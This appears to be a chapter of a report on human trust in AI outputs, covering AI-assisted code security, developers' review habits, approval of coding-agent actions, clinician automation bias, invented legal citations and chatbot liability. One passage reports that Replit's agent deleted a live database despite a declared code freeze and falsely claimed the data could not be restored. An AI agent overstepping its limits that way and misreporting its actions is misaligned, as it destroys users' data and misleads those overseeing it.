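Security is harder to judge than speed, because insecure code usually works until somebody attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, five short programming tasks with security pitfalls. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the internet. The table shows how many solutions had no security mistakes.

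| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of participants with AI wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. In such an attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name, and the program runs it. The assistant often wrote code with this vulnerability, but the code added the record correctly, so it would have passed a test of whether the function worked.

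Participants with AI nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did in every task. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with AI rated its security 3.5 out of 5 on average, while those without AI rated it 2.0.

People who trusted the assistant more also tended to write less secure code. In the folder task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure ones. Only about four people with AI solved that task securely, so the second average is very rough, but it is consistent with how often participants copied the assistant's code. In the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of its outputs, compared with 7% for people with experience. One participant who was weak in JavaScript said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did."

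*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* became a standard citation for the claim that AI makes programmers write worse code and feel more confident in it, but its data don't fully support that claim. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points of that group's results. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for programming experience and security training, the overall difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and no single task showed a clear effect after correction for the number of comparisons. The study also tested Codex, a model that is now several generations old.

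Other experiments from the period found less harm. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students a task in C, and those with Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs while writing more correct code. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that Copilot improved security on the harder problem but made no significant difference on the easier one. The only task on which Perry and colleagues saw no harm was also in C, so the programming language may explain part of the disagreement. The tools were also changing. A replication cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%.

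Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one task with Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers in advance that they would assess security.

In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without AI. For example, none of the encrypted connections checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server.

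After each task, the developers said whether they believed they had solved it securely. Without AI, they disagreed that they had in 8 of 44 cases, and with Copilot in 3 of 44. The difference is in the same direction as the 2022 result but could be due to chance. Both groups rarely recognised a problem, so some of the overconfidence that people attribute to AI seems to be overconfidence about security that developers had before they had assistants. However, the standard of full security was strict, and developers who chose the neutral answer counted as not having recognised the problem.

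Copilot could have fixed some of the mistakes. When the researchers later prompted it to improve the code according to security best practice, it corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which a developer had allowed an outdated encryption standard, but it added the missing server check in only 42% of cases. During the experiment, two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot.

Developers who know about security don't always raise it with their AI tools. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the interviews, most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and many named specific weaknesses they worried about. Minutes later, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the model. Only two noticed flaws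 that the task had not pointed out, one of whom saw that the new code would let any user edit anyone else's profile.

Of the two who noticed flaws, one had entered the profession before AI tools were common and the other while they were spreading. A sample of 14 people is too small to show that experience makes no difference, but this agrees with the test of AI-written assertions, in which years of programming did not measurably improve people's judgement. The setting may also have lowered the developers' standards. One was satisfied with the result during the session but said it wouldn't satisfy him in his real job.

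### How people check code

Nearly half of Stack Overflow's respondents say trust depends on verification, so it matters what they count as verification. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected 527 written accounts from scientists who program, most of them at American universities, and could classify 506. Each scientist described one recent task and how they decided the AI's output was acceptable.

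| Check described | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

Running the code is a better check for some tasks than for others. If a scientist asks AI to get rid of an error message, she can see whether the message has gone. But if she asks it to merge two tables of patients, the program may run without an error and still drop everyone whose name has an accent. Several scientists also took a chart as proof of its own correctness, and one called the result "literally visually validated". A scientist can see from a chart whether the bars are the right colour, but not whether the code left out a tenth of the data.

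The scientists also rated how confident they were that they could evaluate the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to which checks they described or how many. It correlated with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). A scientist who believes that ChatGPT is good at statistics therefore also tends to believe that she would catch its statistical mistakes. Scientists with less than about four years of programming experience rated the tool above themselves for the task they described, and those with more experience did the opposite.

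The accounts include only what people thought worth writing down about one episode, so they probably undercount routine checks. They also date from the summer of 2025, when most of these scientists were copying code from a chatbot.

Professional developers describe more thorough habits. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 63% said they compared an agent's code with the requirements, 56% said they read the changes line by line in a "diff", which shows the old and new code together, and 38% said they relied on automated tests. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

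Checking AI output takes up part of the time that AI saves. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying Copilot's suggestions. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 76 programmers in which those with AI gave more of their attention to evaluating and verifying results than those without it. But the researchers put people who rarely used AI in the group without it, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

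### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent that runs commands, reads files or connects to other systems can do harm that doesn't appear in the finished code, such as deleting a database. Many agents therefore ask the developer for permission before they act.

Developers who read an agent's code carefully don't necessarily read its requests for permission to act carefully. Among the 105 people in the survey who closely reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

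Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report being more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance isn't a mistake. Part of the gap may also remain because heavy users hear more stories and see more prompts than the adjustment captured.

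In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, so that an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether most actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with data showing that users had approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.9%. The rate means little without knowing which requests deserved approval, and the same is true of coding assistants' acceptance logs.

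For an Anthropic experiment, a research company hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

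Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the conditions probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had little to lose because the test environment contained none of their own files, so many of them may have shown indifference more than trust. The fall during the session is harder to explain this way, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

### Complacency or better-aimed trust

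Over months of use, developers check an agent's individual actions less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

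Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Two other explanations could account for part of the pattern. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may simply have been adjusting it to their preferences. Users who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a request. More interruptions therefore don't prove that experienced users pay closer attention.

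In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% interrupted the agent because it had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% interrupted because it was about to run a risky command. This is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans. Developers know what they want, so they can easily spot a plan that misses it, but to judge a long command they have to work out what it would do.

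Experienced users may thus trust agents appropriately in one respect and be complacent in another. They watch the direction of the work, where their knowledge is good, but pay less attention to single actions, where a mistake may be rarer but worse. Interrupting the agent doesn't make up for this, because users notice damage such as a deleted database only after it has happened. Developers in the survey who gave agents more freedom also didn't report using more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access.

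Usage records alone can't settle the question, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Two developers each approve 900 automatically and read the other 100 carefully, stopping 80% of the harmful actions they read. The first has learned which actions are risky, so the 100 she reads include 9 of the harmful ones, and she stops about 7. The second reads 100 at random and stops 0.8 on average. A third developer glances at all 1,000 and stops 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, or about 1.4 on average.

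| Developer | Approved automatically | Harmful actions stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the 100 riskiest | 90% | 7.2 of 10 |
| Reads 100 at random | 90% | 0.8 of 10 |
| Glances at everything | 0% | 1.4 of 10 |

The first two developers look identical in a log of approvals, although one stops nine times as many harmful actions as the other. The developer who never uses automatic approval looks the most careful but does only slightly better than the one who reads at random. Less frequent checking can therefore come with either better or worse protection.

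To tell these developers apart, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful, including those nobody stopped, and then check whether experienced users' attention falls mainly on those actions. They would also have to follow the same people over time. People who distrust an agent tend to stop using it, so comparing beginners with veterans wouldn't isolate the effect of experience. Researchers would also need to record when each interruption happened relative to the damage, since stopping an agent after it deletes a file doesn't prevent the deletion.

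To find out whether the trust is warranted, researchers would instead have to change the agent's reliability and see whether people's checking changes too. Companies come close to doing this whenever they release a new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and according to Anthropic's summary, the growth was smooth across model releases. If users had been responding to what each model could do, these stretches might have jumped in length when a better model arrived. The smooth growth looks more like users becoming familiar with the tool, although they may also need months to learn what a new model can handle.

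In a stricter test, a company could make an agent slightly less reliable for some experienced users and record how long they took to start checking its work more. The users would agree to this beforehand and work in a protected environment, but the company wouldn't tell them when the change happened. Users with well-calibrated trust should notice within days, and first in the kinds of work where the agent had become worse.

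## What unwarranted trust does to applications

Checking a model's output takes time or money, so even a careful person doesn't check everything. A check pays for itself if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

error rate × harm per error × share of errors caught > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are wrong, each error does £500 of harm, and a check catches 60% of errors. The check prevents an average of £6 of harm per output, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. If a better model is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same check is worth £1.50.

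A person who follows this rule checks less as models improve. The table shows what happens if each check costs £3.

| Error rate | Value of a check | Worth £3? | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £6.00 | Yes | 20 | 8 |
| 0.9% | £2.70 | No | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5% | £1.50 | No | 5 | 5 |

The second model makes less than half as many errors as the first, but more of them go uncaught. Skipping the check is still cheaper, because 9 errors cost £4,500, while 8 errors and 1,000 checks cost £7,000.

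The person who pays for the checks may not be the one who suffers the harm. Suppose the builder of an application bears a tenth of the harm, through refunds and complaints, and the users bear the rest. Even at an error rate of 2%, a check is then worth only 60p to the builder, who won't spend £3 on it.

Someone who stops checking a model's output also stops learning how often the model is wrong. If an update raises the error rate from 0.5% back to 2%, she will carry on as before. Her trust is then no longer warranted, even if it was well calibrated when she stopped checking.

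The value of a check also depends on who makes it. A pharmacist might catch 60% of the errors in a tool's drug summaries, and a programmer 5%. At an error rate of 2%, the programmer's check is worth 50p. The programmer may be right to skip it, but that is not evidence that the summaries are safe to publish.

People seem to check AI output less when checking takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise settled for "efficient, not perfect, oversight" of their coding agents.

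### Vulnerabilities in vibe-coded applications

Checking is especially expensive for vibe coders who can't read the code, because they would have to hire someone who can. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines vibe-coded applications once they are public.

The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for traces left by two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials, poorly documented projects and very small or very large ones. From the rest, they kept the 9,041 projects that an AI had started and in which it had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the recorded changes. Nearly all were web applications, and the typical project had about eight days between its first and last recorded changes.

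Deng and colleagues then picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were live on the internet. AI agents audited each one four times, using different models and instructions. After removing duplicates and weak candidates, two of the researchers checked the remaining 1,287 candidate vulnerabilities by hand and confirmed 1,186.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were high or critical severity. The most common type, which affected 64% of the applications, let people see or do things that should have been off limits. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information in this way.

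The researchers traced each vulnerability to one of eight causes, using the code and the record of changes.

| Cause | Example | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a security rule that the request didn't mention | The page displays outside text without making it safe first | 55.5% |
| Design fit only for a demonstration | Secret login tokens sit in the browser, barely disguised | 14.7% |
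| Protection added in one place only | New functions require a key, but 11 older ones don't | 9.3% |
| Repair that weakened security | A fixed password bypasses a login error | 8.4% |
| Safety step left to the user | The user publishes a backup containing people's details | 6.1% |
| Unfinished work | The login page never checks the password | 4.2% |
| Invented technical facts | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist | 1.1% |
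| Insecure instructions | The instructions call for a simple letter-shifting cipher to hide a key | 0.8% |

Deng and colleagues did not compare the applications with human-written ones, so these figures don't show that AI builds less secure applications than people do. In the experiments by Perry and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues, most of the code people wrote without AI was insecure too. Deng and colleagues' sample also leaves out projects in which people rewrote much of the AI's code, and those may have been more secure.

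Deng and colleagues did not ask the builders what they knew or believed, so the share of flaws due to misplaced trust is uncertain. Four of the causes, which account for 37% of the vulnerabilities, could also result from haste: designing for the demonstration, protecting one page and forgetting another, switching off a safeguard to get rid of an error, and leaving the password check for later. Conventional teams make the same mistakes, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, but they have code review and release checks to catch them.

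Misplaced trust is a more likely explanation where the builder assumed that the agent had done something it hadn't. This could be the case for invented functions and safety steps left to the user, which together make up 7% of the flaws. Misplaced trust may or may not explain the largest group, the unmentioned security rules. A professional may know such a rule and skip it, while a beginner may not know that it exists and rely on the agent to follow it. Depending on how many builders were beginners, misplaced trust might explain from about 7% to 63% of the flaws.

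A second experiment helps to interpret that largest group. Deng and colleagues recreated the state of the code just before 70 of the vulnerabilities appeared and asked an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra to do the same task again. With a short request of the kind a beginner might write, in 24% of runs the agent broke security rules that the request didn't mention. When the request added that the code should be ready for production, the figure fell to 6%. The model could evidently follow many of these rules, but it did so less often when the request didn't imply that they mattered. A beginner who correctly judges that the agent can follow such rules may therefore still be wrong to trust it to follow them unasked.

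Adding technical detail to a request can make the resulting code less secure. Across all 70 vulnerabilities, the flaw returned in 26% of runs with the short request and 46% with a longer one full of technical instructions, which the agent tended to follow literally. A stronger model did no better than Terra. In about a fifth of the runs in which a flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk and still delivered insecure code. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw, though a warning inside the code is of little use to someone who doesn't read code.

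The decision to publish may be the clearest sign of misplaced trust. Only about 11% of the 9,041 projects were live. A hurried professional knows that she skipped the security review and can keep real users away until she has done it, but a builder who believes that a working application is safe has no reason to wait.

Unwarranted trust in generated code mainly harms people who never decided to trust it. Deng and colleagues cite an official 2025 record of a severe vulnerability in sites generated by Lovable that let strangers read users' data without logging in. A customer who types her address into such a site can't see who wrote the code or whether anyone reviewed it. Deng and colleagues add that many agents leave security review and maintenance to the builder, who may be the person least able to do them.

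### The database that Replit's agent erased

An agent that acts on its own can do damage before anyone publishes anything. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), the danger grows once an agent can run commands, because a mistake can then affect the developer's own computer. It grows again once people review only the finished result, because a mistake can then reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it.

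Dhanorkar and colleagues give the example of the coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it. The agent erased production databases, which hold the live data that an application depends on. In the best-known case, in July 2025, it deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had declared a freeze during which it was to change nothing. It also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

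The misplaced trust lay in treating an instruction to change nothing as a safeguard. Such an instruction works only if the agent follows it, whereas denying the agent access to the live database would have prevented the deletion even if it ignored its instructions. The deletion alone isn't evidence of misplaced trust, because a tired human developer could have typed the same command. Lemkin, who was both builder and user, bore the immediate loss himself. He would have lost more if he had accepted the agent's report that the data were gone.

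### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine offers better evidence than software about the effects of trust, because researchers can give doctors advice known to be wrong. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 15,000 decisions from four such studies. It reports a total of 330 clinicians, although the groups it describes add up to 314. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer.

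The researchers calculated two odds ratios. The first, for automation bias, compares how often clinicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The second, for what they call self-anchoring bias, compares how often clinicians stuck to a wrong answer after right advice with how often they accepted the advice. A ratio above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response.

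| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Decisions with AI per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 | 12 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Knee scans | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 | 19 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 6 |
| All four | | | 0.19 | 2.00 | 11 |

Clinicians with a right answer kept it roughly five times as often as they gave it up when the AI's advice was wrong. They also rejected right advice about twice as often as they accepted it when their own answer was wrong. Their main problem was therefore under-reliance, which was worst among radiologists reading knee scans. Those radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided, about as often as the AI, so they had some reason to prefer their own judgement, but they turned down most of the advice that would have corrected them.

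The overall figures mostly reflect endoscopy, which accounted for 12,000 of the decisions. Clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis first, which may also have made them more stubborn than they would be at work.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A short run of correct suggestions had a large effect even on people with strong professional reasons to check for themselves, although experience gave them some protection.

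The most direct randomised trial with a chatbot is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

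Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The effect was probably about twice as large on the three cases with faulty recommendations, since the other three recommendations were sound. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes doctors who may never have seen the errors.

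Both groups in the trial had AI, so it shows how wrong advice affected doctors compared with right advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare aided with unaided diagnosis. Right advice greatly improved their diagnoses, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in another randomised study, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

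The balance of benefit and harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a system whose errors occurred naturally. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered, saw the system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

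Sources that seemed to support the system's answer made physicians more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they didn't. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the system's answer and 23 of 25 if they didn't, though these are very few cases. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already leaned towards the answer.

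Nobody in these experiments was ill, but in a clinic the patient would bear most of the harm from a diagnosis that a model made worse, as sicker Black patients did when health systems relied on an algorithm that predicted costs. The patient may not even know that the doctor consulted a model.

### Members of the public as their own doctors

People without medical training can also ask a chatbot directly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read about a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

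The researchers first gave the full cases directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model did just as well at choosing an action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times as high.

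Over-reliance explains only part of this. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were right, compared with 39% of those participants listed afterwards. Participants therefore chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance, much like User A, who accepted answers at random.

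Some of the errors were dangerous. Two participants described a hypothetical subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's conversation.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may ask better questions and give better advice, but the gap between the two measurements should still concern builders. A company that tested only the model would expect its application to name a relevant condition 95% of the time, when the real figure was about a third. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated users, which a builder could easily do. The simulated users got better results than the real participants, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

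### Invented legal citations

A lawyer who cites an earlier case can usually find out within minutes whether it exists. Suppose each check takes £10 of her time and always exposes an invented case, and that filing one would cost her £5,000 in penalties and extra work. By the rule for when a check is worthwhile, she should look up every citation unless fewer than one in 500 is invented. Checking is much cheaper and much more effective for her than for a vibe coder who can't read code.

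Citations invented by AI still reach the courts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin listed 1,434 cases worldwide on 14 May 2026. (A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or that its supposed source doesn't support.) The count covers only cases that somebody noticed and recorded, and it can't be turned into an error rate without the number of filings prepared with AI. But the problem has been in the news since 2023, and awareness of it hasn't been enough to stop it.

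Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing citations invented by AI tools. They have treated these filings as a failure to verify and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse. In a Canadian child custody dispute, a lawyer filed citations invented by ChatGPT, and the judge ordered her to pay costs and audit all her files. In another Canadian case, a judge ordered a lawyer to explain why she should not be held in contempt of court.

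The lawyer therefore bears much of the loss, which is unusual among these examples and ought to encourage checking. But her opponent's lawyers may also spend hours looking for a case that doesn't exist, and her client may end up with a weaker argument and a longer dispute. Some lawyers probably skipped the check because they trusted the model, and others because they were short of time. The database doesn't show which reason applied, and a careless lawyer could also copy a wrong citation from a colleague. An entirely invented case is still better evidence of misplaced trust than a wrong page number, because someone working from real documents is unlikely to cite an invented case by mistake.

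### Advisers that organisations endorse

Customers have more reason to trust a chatbot on an airline's website than one they find themselves, because the airline knows its own rules and chose to put the chatbot there. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about how to claim a discounted fare after a death in the family. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website.

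The passenger recovered his loss because he noticed it and brought a claim. Many people who receive wrong advice about a fare or a benefit will do neither. If a university's chatbot wrongly tells a student that she doesn't qualify for a grant, she may not apply. She then misses out on the money, and the university may never learn of the error.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies relevant to how people handle false information from such advisers. They wanted to know whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they then rely on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured suspicion or checking. Most of the evidence came from similar situations, such as quizzes and simulated advice, and very little came from organisations' real chatbots. Researchers therefore don't yet know whether an organisation's name makes people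 check less than they would with a search engine.

Evidence from those similar situations gives some reason for concern. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people choosing a car were more satisfied with a language-model search tool than with ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. An organisation that measured customer satisfaction would have considered this a success.

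Many organisations add a notice that their chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such a notice gives limited legal protection, since tribunals and courts have considered how organisations and professionals verify information as well as whether they gave a warning. An organisation may also advertise its chatbot as reliable, which gives customers a reason to ignore the notice. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against some exaggerated claims. In January 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

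Customers often can't check the answers they rely on. The airline could compare its chatbot's answers with its own rules far more cheaply than thousands of passengers could, and it knows when those rules change. Holding the organisation liable moves the loss to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. In the earlier calculation, a builder who bore a tenth of the harm would instead bear all of it, so a check would be worth £6 to him instead of 60p.

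### What distrust costs

Rejecting a model's advice can do as much harm as accepting it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians were right 47% of the time.

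Over 100 of the hard cases, a generalist who always followed the system would accept all 17 of its errors. She would still get about 47 fewer diagnoses wrong than a generalist who always ignored it, so her patients would be much better off.

The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage. The 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than doctors"), reports the objection that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital. But with a gap of 47 points, a specialist could do much better than a generalist and still benefit from the advice.

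Giving doctors a good model doesn't ensure that they benefit from it. In a randomised trial from 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

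Distrust may not be the only reason. Some doctors may have asked the model poor questions or left out details, as Bean's participants did. The clinicians in the studies by Campagner and colleagues saw the advice on the screen without having to ask for it, so their rejection of correct advice is better evidence of under-reliance.

The rule for when a check pays has to allow for this too. A person who checks outputs will sometimes reject a right one, so the full comparison is:

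error rate × harm per error × share of errors caught > cost of the check + (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs rejected × harm per rejection

For the model that is wrong 0.5% of the time, a check prevents £1.50 of harm. If the checker also rejects 1% of right outputs, and each of these rejections does £200 of harm, they do an average of about £2 of harm per output. The check then does more harm than good even if it is free. If the model were wrong 2% of the time, the same checker would be worth using as long as each check cost less than about £4.

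Doctors can harm patients by trusting an AI model too little as well as too much, but patients are even less likely to find out when the cause was distrust. An invented citation can be recorded in a public database, and an auditor can find a flaw in an application, but nobody keeps a list of the correct diagnoses that doctors saw on a screen and rejected. Reports of harm from real use will therefore tend to make over-reliance look like the larger problem, even in fields where experiments find more under-reliance.

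## What brings trust into line with reliability

A remedy for over-reliance can seem to work just by making people more reluctant to accept anything. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users accept 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A stern warning then lowers both rates to 70%. Users now accept 4 fewer wrong answers, but they also reject 16 more right ones. They trust the model less, but their trust is no better calibrated. For that, a remedy has to widen the gap between the two rates:

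gap = P(accept | AI right) − P(accept | AI wrong)

The warning leaves the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers at zero. If it had lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 70% and of right ones only to 88%, the gap would have grown to 18 points, though people would have rejected one or two more right answers.

Seeing the correct answers helped students in Jones and colleagues' experiments recognise a bad adviser, but few applications can supply those answers. Most remedies therefore try to help people judge an answer before they act on it.

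### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation might let a user notice a mistake in the reasoning behind an answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with about 100 people in each group. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so participants had to catch some of its errors to outperform it.

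Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence in it. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate with this help, while the AI alone was 84% accurate. When the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced it, people's accuracy was 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any of the tasks, even when a person had written them. Explanations tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and exam questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong.

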